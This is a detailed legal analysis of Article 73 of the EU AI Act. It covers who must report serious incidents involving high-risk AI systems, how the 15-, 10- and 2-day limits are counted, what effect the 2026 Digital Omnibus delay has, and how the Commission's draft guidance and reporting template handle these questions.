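# Serious-incident reporting deadlines under Article 73 of the EU AI Act

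## What Article 73 requires, of whom, and from what date

Article 73 of the European Union's AI Act requires companies that supply high-risk AI systems in the EU to tell a public authority when one of those systems has led to serious harm. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 73* page, the company must report immediately once it has established a causal link between the system and the harm, or a reasonable likelihood of one. It must report at most 15 days after it or, where applicable, the organisation using the system becomes aware of the incident. The limit is 10 days if someone has died, and two days if the system has seriously and irreversibly disrupted critical infrastructure or the case is a "widespread infringement", roughly a breach of EU law that harms people in several member states. The better reading is that the duty does not yet bind anyone in December 2026, because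 an amendment of July 2026 postponed the rules that determine which systems are high-risk.

### The systems and the companies

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, entered into force on 1 August 2024. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview describes it as the world's first comprehensive legal framework for AI. The Act sorts AI systems by the risk they pose. It bans nine practices, including social scoring. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to disclosure duties, and most other systems carry no duties. The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions* put that share at 85%, an estimate from the time of the original proposal. High-risk AI systems are the tier just below the banned practices. Companies may sell them only if they meet requirements on matters such as risk management, data quality, logging and human oversight, and must keep monitoring them afterwards.

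An AI system can be high-risk because of its use or because of the product it belongs to. Annex III lists eight areas of use, including hiring (CV-sorting software is a typical case), education, credit, biometric identification and the supply of water, gas and electricity. Annex I lists EU product-safety laws. If a product covered by those laws needs a third-party conformity assessment, an AI system is high-risk when it is that product or a safety component of it. The Commission gives AI for robot-assisted surgery as an example.

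Article 73 does not apply to AI in the products covered by Section B of Annex I, as the consolidated text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) shows. These are mostly transport products, such as cars, trains, drones and marine equipment, and only a handful of the Act's provisions apply to AI in them. A fatal crash of a self-driving car therefore falls under vehicle law, even though the Commission's answers name autonomous vehicles as a possible example of a high-risk system. In July 2026 the legislators moved machinery into Section B as well. The Commission must now add requirements that reflect Article 73 to the EU's Machinery Regulation, and these must apply by 2 August 2028, according to the official text reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

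A provider of an Annex III system may conclude that the system poses no significant risk despite its area of use, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. No Article 73 report is then due unless an authority overturns that assessment. The Commission wanted to exempt these systems from registration in an EU database, but Parliament and Council refused, according to the law firm Cooley. Authorities can therefore find the systems and ask for the provider's assessment.

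The provider is whoever develops an AI system, or has it developed, and markets it or puts it into service under their own name, whether they are based in the EU or outside it. The deployer is the organisation that uses the system under its own authority, such as an employer that screens job applications with a software company's tool. If the tool rejects applicants unlawfully, the software company, as provider, must report it. A company that turns someone else's system into a high-risk one becomes its provider. The amended Act will then require the original provider to share what it knows about the system's limitations and failure modes, unless it had clearly ruled out such a change. The Act does not cover laboratory research and testing before a system reaches the market, or systems exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

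### What counts as a serious incident

Article 3(49) defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction that leads, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm, listed in points (a) to (d).

| Harm | Point of Article 3(49) | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|---|
| Death of a person | (a) | 10 days |
| Serious harm to a person's health | (a) | 15 days |
| Serious and irreversible disruption of the management or operation of critical infrastructure | (b) | 2 days |
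| Infringement of EU-law obligations that protect fundamental rights | (c) | 15 days, or 2 if the infringement is widespread |
| Serious harm to property or the environment | (d) | 15 days |

An AI system can cause a serious incident indirectly. For example, a system that ranks emergency calls can cause one by placing a heart attack low in the queue, even though a human dispatcher sends the ambulance. But the harm must have happened, so Article 73 does not require a report of a near miss, such as when an operator stops the system just in time.

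Point (b) requires disruption that is both serious and irreversible. Read literally, it is hard to apply to a power cut that engineers repair within hours, however many homes it reaches, so the shortest deadline may not cover the failures that people would most expect it to cover. Point (c) has no threshold of seriousness, so one infringement of a protected right appears to be enough. The Act does not define "serious", but the Commission has offered its own reading of these terms in draft guidance.

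The Act's definition of a serious incident covers all AI systems, but Article 73 requires reports only for high-risk ones. If an ordinary chatbot contributes to a death, that can be a serious incident under the Act without requiring a report under Article 73. Article 55 places a separate duty on providers of the most capable general-purpose models.

Article 3(61) defines a widespread infringement as an act or omission that breaches EU law protecting the interests of individuals and meets either of two tests. The first test is met if the breach has harmed, or is likely to harm, the collective interests of individuals living in at least two member states other than the one where it originated or took place, where the provider or its authorised representative is established or, if the deployer committed the breach, where the deployer is established. The second is met if the same operator (a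 provider, deployer, importer or distributor, for example) is committing breaches with common features, such as the same unlawful practice, in at least three member states at once, and these have harmed or are likely to harm the collective interests of individuals.

If a hiring tool marks down older applicants, the case meets the residence test when an Irish provider introduced the bias in Ireland and the applicants live in Spain and Italy. It meets the repetition test when a German recruitment agency uses the tool on applicants in Germany, France and Poland at the same time. Germany counts as one of the three required countries.

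Article 73 does not make clear whether a widespread infringement of ordinary consumer rules alone must be reported. EU law protecting individuals includes these rules, so it is wider than the fundamental-rights obligations in point (c). The two-day limit in Article 73(3) applies to "the report referred to in paragraph 1", and paragraph 1 covers only serious incidents. On a strict reading, such an infringement therefore has a deadline but no underlying duty to report. Paragraph 3 could also be read as creating the duty itself. The wording slightly favours the strict reading, because the two days start when the provider or deployer becomes aware of "that incident".

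### Where the report goes

The provider must report to the market surveillance authority of each member state where the incident occurred. These national authorities can demand documentation and order corrective measures. For AI in a lift or a toy, the authority is normally the one that already supervises those products. For a bank's credit-scoring system, it is normally the financial supervisor. For police and border systems, it is a data protection authority or another body that meets the same conditions.

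The authority must take appropriate measures within seven days after receiving a report. It must notify the Commission of the incident immediately, whether or not it has acted, and in a case under point (c) it must also inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The provider must investigate the incident, assess the risk and take corrective action. Until it has told the authorities, it may not alter the system in a way that could affect a later evaluation of the causes.

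Since July 2026, the amended Article 75 has given the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises general-purpose AI models, exclusive competence over AI systems developed by the same company or corporate group as the general-purpose model they are built on. The AI Office is also competent for systems that are, or are part of, a very large online platform or search engine designated under the EU's Digital Services Act. If such a system is high-risk, its provider reports serious incidents to the AI Office within the same time limits. For example, a company that builds a CV-screening tool on a language model it trained itself will report to the AI Office, while a start-up that builds the same tool on a licensed model will report to the authorities of the country where the incident occurred.

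National authorities still supervise several kinds of system even when the provider uses its own model: AI in Annex I products, safety components of critical infrastructure, systems for the administration of justice, and certain systems provided by law enforcement bodies, border authorities and financial institutions. Infrastructure reports due within two days will therefore usually go to a national authority.

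The AI Office must promptly pass the information to the authority of the member state where the provider or its legal representative is situated, which may not be the state where the harm occurred. If a provider with a representative in Ireland reports an incident in Portugal, the new Article 75(1a) requires the AI Office to notify the Irish market surveillance authority but does not by itself require it to notify the Portuguese one. The AI Office's procedures are also unfinished. In November 2026, the Future of Life Institute's *Feedback on the Draft Implementing Regulation on AI Office Enforcement Proceedings* (2026) was still addressing draft rules on limitation periods and access to the file.

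### When the duty starts

The Act first set 2 August 2026 as its general starting date, with AI in Annex I products to follow a year later. Technical standards and the creation of national authorities then ran late, and in November 2025 the Commission proposed a delay. Under its proposal, the rules would start only after the Commission decided that standards and other tools were ready. Parliament and Council rejected this and chose fixed dates, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). They also separated the amendment from a larger package of digital laws so that it would take effect before August, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. The amendment, Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 or the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before the original starting date.

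Article 73 has formally applied since 2 August 2026, because the Omnibus did not postpone it by name. The amended Article 113 keeps that date as the general rule, with exceptions. The exception for high-risk systems covers Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which will apply from 2 December 2027 to Annex III systems and from 2 August 2028 to Annex I systems. Article 73 is in Chapter IX, for which Article 113 makes no exception.

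Article 6, the provision in Chapter III, Section 1 that classifies systems as high-risk, does not yet apply. The Act's list of definitions has no entry for "high-risk AI system" that could be used instead. Article 73 formally applies, but its reporting duty currently binds nobody, because it covers providers of high-risk AI systems and no system legally has that status until Article 6 applies.

Digital Policy Alert, a tracker of digital regulation, instead lists incident reporting as applying from 2 August 2026 to providers of AI in Annex I, Section A products, and describes the Omnibus as having brought the duty forward. This reading has a textual basis. The old Article 113 delayed the classification of Annex I systems "and the corresponding obligations in this Regulation" until August 2027, and that wording is broad enough to include Article 73. The Omnibus replaced it with a clause confined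 to Chapter III. Read literally, the change gives manufacturers of toys and lifts a year less to prepare, although the Omnibus was meant to give companies more time.

Article 111(2) is hard to reconcile with that view. If a high-risk system reached the market before Chapter III's date of application, the Regulation, apart from its prohibitions, applies to the system's operators only if the design changes significantly from that date on. Every system on sale in December 2026 reached the market before that date, so Article 73 creates no present duty to report, even if such a system is already regarded as high-risk. The recitals, which explain the legislators' purposes, support the same conclusion. According to Recital 42, the new machinery rules, which must mirror Article 73 among other provisions, apply from August 2028 to align with the start of the AI Act's own high-risk rules.

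The Commission and most law firms treat the high-risk regime as postponed, though few discuss Article 73 separately. The Commission's answers give December 2027 and August 2028 for "the obligations" on high-risk systems, and say enforcement of the Act generally starts in August 2026. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) uses similarly broad terms. Pinsent Masons' *Rules on ‘high-risk’ AI to be delayed under EU ‘omnibus’ deal* (2026) is the most explicit, naming incident reporting among the duties of the delayed regime, but the firm published it before the final text existed. Cuatrecasas and SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* tie the new dates specifically to Chapter III, Sections 1 to 3, which is accurate and leaves open when Article 73 applies.

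Some systems will stay outside Article 73 even after the new dates. Recital 39 applies the exemption in Article 111(2) to a whole type and model, so if one unit lawfully reached the market before the relevant date, the provider may keep selling more without additional obligations as long as the design stays the same. A hiring tool that first went on sale in November 2027 and was never significantly redesigned would never come under the reporting duty. How often this happens will depend on how authorities treat routine software updates, since the Act does not define a significant change in design. Providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030, even if the design has not changed.

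## How the 15-day, 10-day and 2-day limits run

Article 73 requires providers to report immediately, and each of the three limits sets the latest date for doing so. A provider that knows enough to report on day one but waits until day fourteen has broken Article 73, even though it met the 15-day limit. How much a provider must know before it has to report depends on the kind of harm.

### What sets off the duty

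Under Article 73(2), the general trigger is an established or reasonably likely causal link. The European Commission's *Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) treats an incident as the cause of harm if the harm would not have happened without it. It appears to equate "reasonably likely" with more probable than not.

Article 73(4) sets a lower threshold for deaths, requiring only a suspected causal link. Under Article 73(3), which covers widespread infringements and critical infrastructure, the provider must report immediately, and within two days of becoming aware of the incident, regardless of what it has found out about the cause.

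The outer limits run from awareness of the incident. Article 73(2) applies the 15-day limit "in any event", so the time keeps running while engineers look for the cause. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2025) instead says the deadlines start once the provider is aware of a potentially serious incident and has established a link or a reasonable likelihood of one. On that reading, a provider that needed three weeks to find the likely cause would then have another 15 days. The text does not support this, because the report is due immediately once the link is reasonably likely, and an outer limit starting at the same moment would have almost no effect.

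The Act does not define awareness. An incident is "serious" only if it led to harm, so a company could argue that it was not aware of a serious incident until it knew that its system was to blame. A workable reading is that a company becomes aware when it knows of the harm and has a concrete reason to link that harm to its system.

Article 73(2) also requires the reporting period to "take account of the severity" of the incident. *AI incident notification in the EU AI Act* (Karathanasis, 2024) treats severity as a legitimate reason for delay, since a serious incident may leave the provider unable to respond at once. It is more natural to read severity as a reason to report sooner, because paragraphs 3 and 4 set shorter deadlines for particularly grave cases. Severity cannot extend the period beyond 15 days on either reading.

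### Whose knowledge counts

The limits run from the day "the provider or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware of the incident. Deployers, such as employers and emergency services, will often learn of harm before the provider does. If the provider's time limit starts when the deployer becomes aware, the provider can miss the deadline before it has heard of the incident.

The wording gives that reading some support. Article 73(2) mentions the deployer in the clause on awareness but not in the clause on the causal link, which looks deliberate. Article 26(5), reproduced in Eduverse's *Obligations of providers and deployers*, also applies Article 73 "mutatis mutandis" (with the necessary changes) to a deployer that cannot reach the provider. That rule alone would put such a deployer in the provider's place, so Article 73 seems to mention deployers for some further reason.

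But Article 73(5) uses the same phrase for the company that may submit an initial report, where it makes sense only for a deployer that has taken over the reporting. The phrase should have the same meaning a few lines earlier. Article 26(5) also requires a deployer that identifies a serious incident to inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. This gives the provider the information it needs to report the incident.

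The European Commission's draft is inconsistent about whose awareness starts the time limits. Its general explanation counts all three from the provider's awareness, but its passage on critical infrastructure refers to the "provider/deployer". The better reading is the narrower one, that a deployer's awareness starts a limit only when the deployer has to report in the provider's place. Since an authority might disagree, a careful provider will count from the date either of them first became aware, and will require deployers by contract to notify it promptly.

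### Counting the days

The Council of the European Communities' *Regulation (EEC, Euratom) No 1182/71* (1971) sets the EU's general rules for counting time. Article 1 covers acts "of the Council or Commission". The rules very probably apply to the AI Act, because the Council adopted it, although jointly with Parliament.

The day of the event does not count. Weekends and public holidays count, but if the last day falls on one of them, the period runs to the end of the next working day. A period of two days or more must also include at least two working days, which matters most for the two-day limit.

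If a provider becomes aware of an infrastructure failure on a Friday, Saturday is day one and Sunday is day two. The period cannot end on a Sunday, and ending it on Monday would include only one working day, so it ends at midnight at the end of Tuesday.

| Day of awareness | End of the two-day limit, without public holidays |
|---|---|
| Monday | Wednesday |
| Tuesday | Thursday |
| Wednesday | Friday |
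| Thursday | Monday |
| Friday, Saturday or Sunday | Tuesday |

The two-day limit can therefore end four days after the day of awareness. The duty to report immediately has no weekend exception, so a provider that has the facts on Friday evening should not wait until Tuesday.

### A death after a late ambulance

On Wednesday 1 March 2028, software that ranks emergency calls places a caller with chest pain low in the queue. The ambulance comes late and the caller dies. The software first went on sale in January 2028, so the exemption for older systems does not apply.

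The ambulance service, which is the deployer, reviews the call on Thursday 2 March and notices the ranking. It should tell the provider at once but does so only on Monday 6 March. That afternoon an engineer at the provider opens the logs and suspects that the ranking delayed the ambulance. For a death, suspicion is enough, so the provider must now report immediately, which in practice means the same day or the next.

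The ten-day limit, counted from 6 March, ends on Thursday 16 March. If the ambulance service's knowledge starts the clock, the tenth day is Sunday 12 March and the limit moves to Monday 13 March. The provider would then have three fewer days to report because the service was slow to phone.

If the caller had survived with brain damage, the 15-day limit would have applied and ended on Tuesday 21 March. Article 73 has no rule for a patient who dies before the 15 days are up. If the caller died on 18 March, ten days from the provider's first awareness would already have passed. It would be odd to hold the provider to a limit that expired before it applied. The sensible course is for the provider to report as soon as it learns of the death, and by 21 March at the latest.

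### A hiring tool that discriminates in three countries

A Dutch company sells a hiring tool, also new in January 2028, to employers in Ireland, Italy and Spain. On Thursday 2 March an Italian employer complains that the tool has been rejecting qualified women. Unlawful discrimination infringes a fundamental-rights obligation, so on the wording of the Act the company has 15 days to report, until Friday 17 March. Under the European Commission's draft, only infringements that significantly interfere with rights on a large scale are reportable, and one employer's complaint might not qualify.

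The company tests the tool, and on Friday 10 March it finds the same pattern in Ireland and Spain. The case is now a widespread infringement, and the two-day limit ends on Tuesday 14 March, even if the company does not yet know why the tool prefers men.

The date of awareness is open to dispute. An Italian official might argue that the company knew enough on 2 March, since the same software was running in all three countries. The two-day limit would then have ended on Monday 6 March, eight days earlier. The company has the stronger argument if it had no evidence from the other countries, because Article 73 refers to the day it "becomes aware", not the day it should have become aware.

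The company has to report in all three countries. The deadlines can differ because the 1971 rules use the public holidays of the state where the action is due. If the company had found the pattern on Wednesday 15 March, its Italian report would have been due on Friday 17 March. That Friday is St Patrick's Day, a public holiday in Ireland, so the Irish report would have been due on Monday 20 March.

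### After the first report

Article 73(5) allows a provider to submit an incomplete initial report when necessary to report on time, followed by a complete one. It sets no deadline for the complete report and no minimum content for the initial one. A provider could therefore leave its report unfinished for a long time, although it must cooperate if the authority asks for more. NIS2, the EU's cybersecurity directive, is stricter and requires a final report within a month of the incident notification.

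Read strictly, the ban in Article 73(6) on altering the system before informing the authorities applies only to alterations made during an investigation and does not cover emergency repairs. The European Commission's draft goes further and lists software updates, configuration changes, overwritten training data and modified log files among the changes to consider.

A provider can follow the wider reading and still comply with Article 20, which requires it to correct, withdraw, disable or recall a non-compliant system immediately. Article 73(6) requires the provider only to inform the authorities, not to wait for their permission. The Dutch company can send a notice, save a copy of the model and its logs, and repair the tool the same afternoon.

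According to Karathanasis, the measures the authority must take within seven days can include withdrawing or recalling a system that presents a serious risk, if nothing else would remove the risk, and the authority must base that finding on a risk assessment. If the provider of the ambulance software reports on Tuesday 7 March, the authority has until Tuesday 14 March. Article 73(8) does not exempt initial reports, so the seven days probably start with the initial report even if it is incomplete, and the authority may have to decide before anyone knows the cause.

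Even if the provider and the authority use all the time available, the authority should act within about 22 days of the provider becoming aware of the incident in an ordinary case, 17 days in a case involving a death, and nine days in a case with a two-day limit, plus any extension for weekends. Karathanasis says the authority notifies the Commission through RAPEX, the EU's rapid exchange system for dangerous products.

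### Penalties for a late report

The law firm Latham & Watkins' *European Commission Publishes Draft Guidance on Reporting Serious AI Incidents* (2025) puts the fine for breaching the reporting obligations at up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. Those amounts come from Article 99(4), which applies them only to a list of provisions that does not include Article 73, as the consolidated text in Eduverse's *Remedies and penalties* shows. In July 2026 the legislators added parts of Article 25 to the list, but not Article 73.

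The list includes providers' obligations under Article 16, which cover incident reporting indirectly in two ways. One is the quality management system that Article 16 requires, which must include procedures for reporting serious incidents. A provider with no such procedures risks the €15 million fine, but it is much harder to fine a provider on this basis if it has good procedures and misses a single deadline.

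Article 16 also requires providers to give the information required by Article 20. Under Article 20(2), a provider that becomes aware that its system presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights must immediately investigate and inform the authorities. Both the ambulance software and the hiring tool would probably present such a risk. A provider that did not inform the authorities about either could face the higher fine for breaching Article 20, whether or not an Article 73 deadline had passed. Latham & Watkins' figure is therefore right for many cases in which a provider fails to inform the authorities, but not for missing an Article 73 deadline alone.

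Deployers are more clearly exposed to the €15 million fine because Article 26 is on the list. An ambulance service that fails to tell the provider immediately risks the fine for that failure alone.

National law sets the penalties for late Article 73 reports, because Article 99(1) requires member states to set penalties for any infringement of the Act. Spain's Ministry for Digital Transformation (2025) announced a preliminary draft law in March 2025, and ESMARTCITY (2025) reported that the draft classed failure to report a serious incident as a very serious infringement. A later bill, which the Congreso de los Diputados (2026) published in June 2026, would make AESIA, the Spanish AI supervision agency, responsible for hiring tools and emergency-call systems and give it the power to impose sanctions. Other countries may set lower fines for the same late report.

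The separate fine of up to €7.5 million or 1% of turnover for incorrect, incomplete or misleading information applies only to replies to a request, so an incomplete initial report does not itself trigger it. When authorities set any fine under Article 99, they must consider, as appropriate, whether the company itself reported the infringement, which gives a late provider some reason to come forward.

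### The medical-device model

The three limits closely resemble those in Article 87 of the EU's 2017 Medical Device Regulation, which requires manufacturers to report serious incidents within 15 days, deaths within 10 and serious public health threats within two. Under both laws, the 15-day limit depends on a reasonably possible causal link, the 10-day limit depends on a suspected one, and the two-day limit has no causal trigger. The medical rules also allow an incomplete initial report and restrict investigations that alter the device.

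The AI Act's wording overlaps with the medical-device rules too much to be a coincidence, but the overlap is the only evidence of copying. The Act's recitals do not present those rules as the model, and no drafting record cited in the commentary on Article 73 settles the question. The Commission later borrowed openly, crediting medical-device guidance in a footnote to its draft guidance as the inspiration for its list of serious harms to health.

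Where the AI Act differs from the medical device rules, it is mostly more lenient. The medical ten-day limit also covers an unanticipated serious deterioration in someone's health, whereas an incident that leaves a person paralysed falls under the AI Act's 15-day limit. Medical device reporting extends to incidents that might have led to harm, as Karathanasis notes, but Article 73 does not. A device manufacturer that is unsure whether an incident is reportable must also report it within the normal time limit, and Article 73 has no such rule.

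### Whether the limits are too short or too long

Latham & Watkins call the timelines tight and the Commission's draft reporting template extensive. Both descriptions are accurate for a provider trying to establish a cause. Proving that a hiring tool discriminates, for example, can mean comparing thousands of decisions, and the employers may hold the records.

The option to file an initial report resolves most of this complaint. No outer limit depends on a proven cause, and a provider can meet the two-day limit with a short account of what it knows. Karathanasis concludes that the option gives providers "every chance" of complying. However, an early report probably starts the authority's seven days and could lead to a recall based on little evidence. That risk is a reason for authorities to start with temporary measures, but it does little to justify longer deadlines for providers.

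The case that the limits are too long is stronger. A software company can send a faulty update to every customer within an hour, and in 15 days the same error can affect thousands of people. Other EU laws set shorter deadlines than the up to 15 days Article 73 allows for a serious injury. The General Data Protection Regulation requires organisations to report personal data breaches within 72 hours, and NIS2 requires an early warning of significant cybersecurity incidents within 24 hours.

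The duty to report immediately is meant to prevent such delays, but it is hard to enforce because an authority would need internal messages or support records to show the day a company first thought a link reasonably likely. A company that monitors its product badly can also report late without missing the outer limit, because it becomes aware of the incident late. The Act's separate duty to monitor systems after sale partly addresses this, and breaching it can lead to the €15 million fine.

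Shortening the 15-day limit would do little to stop companies from starting the count late. Requiring them to report when in doubt, as medical device manufacturers must, would help more. Under the European Commission's draft guidance, a provider should already submit an initial report if it is still unclear after two days whether a disruption to critical infrastructure is irreversible. The final guidance could recommend the same for deaths and injuries whose cause is still uncertain, but only legislators could make it binding.

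## The Commission's draft guidance and template, and the overlap with other reporting laws

Article 73(7) required the European Commission to issue guidance on the reporting duty by 2 August 2025. The Commission published draft guidance and a reporting template on 26 September 2025 and took comments until 7 November. Latham & Watkins expected a final version to apply from 2 August 2026, but the Commission appears not to have published one by early December 2026, 16 months after the deadline. The delay matters less now that the first high-risk rules start in December 2027.

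The draft is unfinished. Several lists end in a bracketed ellipsis, including the one on when a deployer may treat the provider as unreachable, and nothing follows the words "For example:" in the passage on medical devices. The amendments of July 2026 also made parts of it outdated, such as the inclusion of machinery among the products whose providers report under Article 73. In the consultation questionnaire, the European Commission's *Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions guidance on incident reporting*, the AI Office calls the draft a working document that does not prejudge the final decision.

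Respondents to the Commission's consultation on its draft guidance often had only 500 characters to explain why they disagreed, so Pandit (2025) published a longer version of the AI Accountability Lab's answers in *AIAL's comments for Targeted stakeholder consultation on the Commissions Draft Guidance*.

### The reporting template

The template, *Incident Report for Serious Incidents under the AI Act (High-risk AI systems)* (2025), has five sections: administrative details, the AI system, the incident, the provider's analysis and general comments. The provider marks its report as initial, follow-up, final, or initial and final combined. A provider that reported on suspicion can use the final report to conclude that the incident was not reportable.

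A provider with a two-day deadline can fill in most of the first two sections from its own records: names and addresses, the receiving authority, the system's registration number, its intended purpose and the software version. The section on the incident is harder because it requires a description of what went wrong, the likely causality and an estimate of how many users the incident affected, a number that often only the deployers will know. In the section for the provider's analysis, an initial report needs only preliminary findings, any corrective steps so far and the investigations still planned. The provider can leave root causes for the final report. Latham & Watkins' description of the form as extensive therefore fits the final report better than the initial one.

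Initial and follow-up reports must give an expected date for the next report. Article 73(5) sets no deadline for the complete report, and this requirement partly makes up for that, although the provider chooses the date.

The form has two weaknesses that bear on the deadlines. First, it has a box for each kind of harm but none for a widespread infringement, so an official cannot tell from the boxes that a two-day limit applied. Second, it has one field for the date of detection and another for the "manufacturer awareness date of reportability", which was probably carried over from medical-device law, where "manufacturer" is the usual term. The time limits do not start on the awareness date, so including it could make a late report look on time. But because the form shows both dates, an authority can see the gap and ask about it.

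### Causation and thresholds of harm

Paragraph 13 of the European Commission's draft guidance sets out the but-for test of causation and gives four examples of indirect harm. In one, software misreads a medical image, a doctor relies on the result, and the patient is harmed by the wrong diagnosis or treatment. The others concern a refused loan, a patient wrongly classed as low-risk, and a recruitment filter that discards qualified candidates because of their gender or ethnicity. In all four, a person or organisation acts on the system's output, so a human decision between the output and the harm does not break the causal link.

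Paragraph 14 excludes harm caused by unexpected use or unexpected errors by users, but the examples suggest that ordinary reliance on a wrong result is not an unexpected error. If a doctor would have missed a tumour even without the wrong result, the but-for test is not met. A provider can seldom know this within 15 days, but a reasonable likelihood of a causal link is enough to require a report.

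The banking association AFME's *Consultation Response Draft Guidance Article 73 AI Act* (2025) calls the draft's combination of likely and indirect causes confusing without quantitative criteria. A percentage would not help much in deciding whether a particular doctor would have noticed a tumour. Examples of harm too remote to report would be more useful, and the draft has none.

The Commission sets a fairly low threshold for serious harm to health, which includes hospitalisation and temporary impairment of a body function. It counts a disruption of critical infrastructure as irreversible if, for example, the disruption requires rebuilding physical infrastructure, destroys specialised equipment that is not readily available, or corrupts essential records beyond recovery. This is looser than the ordinary meaning of "irreversible", because people can eventually rebuild a substation. A blackout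 that damages nothing still doesn't qualify. In doubtful cases, paragraph 22 requires an initial report.

Under paragraph 27, damage to property is serious if the property can no longer serve its intended purpose. The repair cost or loss in value must also exceed 5% of the purchase price, but exceeding that threshold is not decisive. If a lift cost €100,000, damage of €4,000 would be too small, and damage of €6,000 would be serious only if the lift could no longer serve its purpose. The purchase price is a poor measure for a house bought in 1980, when prices were much lower. A broken €20 toy would meet both tests, though the Commission adds in a footnote that scale and monetary value should generally count too.

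Paragraph 32 settles the doubt about widespread infringements by adopting the strict reading, under which they are reportable only if they are also serious incidents.

### Infringements of fundamental rights

Paragraph 26, the most contestable part of the draft, limits reporting under Article 3(49)(c) to infringements that "significantly interfere with Charter-protected rights on a large scale". The Charter is the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights.

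The Commission reasons that point (c) must be read narrowly because Article 73 concerns only serious incidents. This is circular, because point (c) is itself part of the definition of a serious incident. The legislators included the word "serious" in the points on health, infrastructure, property and the environment, but not in point (c). They could easily have added it, as the OECD did in a definition that the Commission quotes in a footnote, under which a serious AI incident includes "a serious violation of human rights".

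The requirement of large scale is harder to defend than the requirement of significance. One death or one serious injury is enough under point (a), and the Act's rule on widespread infringements uses the number of people and countries affected to shorten the deadline. Suppose police facial recognition wrongly identifies a man, in breach of EU data protection rules, and he spends a week in jail. Under the Act's wording, the provider must report within 15 days, but under paragraph 26 it must report only if the system has made such errors on a large scale.

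The Commission's better argument is the practical one, which warns that without a filter, authorities would receive reports that require no action from them. That is a good reason for authorities to sort reports by urgency or for legislators to amend point (c), but it is a weak basis for guidance that removes a legal duty. A provider that relied on the guidance could lose in court.

AFME pointed out that the missing word "serious" creates ambiguity and that other passages seem to cover single incidents. It also asked for objective criteria for "large scale". The software industry association BSA (2025) asked for a proportionate definition of a serious incident, and DLA Piper (2025) reported broad industry criticism of its undefined terms.

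If the Commission keeps a test of scale, it should measure how many people the fault could affect, not how many have complained. Biased software can treat every applicant who shares a characteristic in the same way. The draft's examples describe patterns, such as a credit-scoring system that excludes people from certain neighbourhoods, and give no numbers. Under that test, the Dutch company with the biased hiring tool would have to report as soon as it had good reason to think the fault lay in the model, even after a single complaint.

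### The 24-hour rules

Article 26(5) requires deployers to inform the provider and the authorities "immediately", which the Commission interprets as within 24 hours. If the provider does not answer within another 24 hours, the deployer may treat it as unreachable and must take over the provider's duties. Providers must respond to the authorities within 24 hours during an investigation.

These periods can take up most of the two-day limit. Suppose a recruitment agency realises at 9 a.m. on a Monday that its hiring tool is rejecting women in three countries. It writes to the provider at 9 a.m. on Tuesday and has no answer by 9 a.m. on Wednesday. The agency must now report in the provider's place by midnight that day, which leaves it 15 hours to report on a system it did not build.

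AFME asked why deployers get 24 hours when providers get 15 days. The shorter deadline is defensible for the deployer's message to the provider, which can be a short email saying what happened. It is less defensible for the notice to the authorities, because the draft does not distinguish that notice from a full report. AFME also proposed that a provider's report should make the deployer's unnecessary. That would be sensible, but it would need an amendment because Article 26(5) requires both.

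AFME also wanted the draft to restrict only system changes that "may significantly affect" an investigation, because responding to an incident usually involves software updates. This objection is weak because a provider may update the system once it has informed the authorities.

### Who is exempt

Two paragraphs of Article 73 limit reporting to infringements of fundamental rights. One of them, paragraph 10, covers AI in medical devices, including devices for laboratory diagnosis. If software that reads scans misses a tumour and the patient dies, the manufacturer reports under medical-device law. If the software misses more tumours in women than in men, and this breaches EU equality rules, the manufacturer must also file an Article 73 report with an authority the member state has chosen for this purpose.

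Article 73(9) limits reporting to rights infringements for Annex III systems placed on the market or put into service "by providers that are subject to" EU laws with equivalent reporting obligations. The exemption therefore depends on the provider as well as the system. In paragraph 56 of the draft, the Commission leaves out the providers when it restates the rule, as if it were enough for the system to be subject to such a law. It then concludes that AI in critical infrastructure needs a report only for rights infringements, because the NIS2 Directive on cybersecurity and the Critical Entities Resilience Directive (CER) already cover those sectors.

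Those directives bind operators of essential services, such as water companies, which usually buy their control software from another firm. If the duties are equivalent, paragraph 9 can benefit a utility that builds its own system or a software firm that NIS2 covers in its own right, but not an ordinary supplier. The legislators made the exemption in paragraph 10 depend only on the type of system, and they chose different words for paragraph 9.

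The Commission's reading also conflicts with the rest of its draft. Under paragraph 18, a provider should treat a severe, irreversible disruption as a serious incident if it learns that an operator has reported the disruption under NIS2 and that the provider's AI system caused it. Paragraph 22 calls for a report within two days. If AI in critical infrastructure were exempt, both passages would be nearly pointless, and the two-day infrastructure limit would apply mainly to unusual cases, such as AI in pressure equipment that wrecks a gas plant.

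The exemption would remove reports of deaths, injuries and environmental damage as well as power cuts. If control software caused a fatal gas explosion, the gas company would notify the body responsible for its resilience, but the software supplier would not have to tell the market surveillance authority, which can order corrections to the same product at other gas companies. This would defeat the first purpose the Commission gives for Article 73, which is early warning. Together, the exemption and the narrow reading of rights infringements would leave such suppliers with almost nothing to report.

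The strongest point for the Commission's reading is that it avoids duplicate reports, and the operator's notice usually arrives sooner. But the Commission was evidently unsure of this reading, since it asked in its questionnaire whether the duties under CER, NIS2 and three other laws are "always", "sometimes" or "never" equivalent to Article 73.

The passage on finance has the same flaw. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) requires banks and other financial firms to report major computer incidents, and paragraph 61 would exempt AI systems for credit scoring and insurance insofar as they "are considered financial entities", which a system cannot be. AFME suggested "ICT systems deployed by financial entities" instead. That wording is coherent, but it would exempt suppliers whose products banks only use. Article 73(9) may exempt a bank that builds its own credit-scoring model,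 but it does not exempt a software company that sells one to banks.

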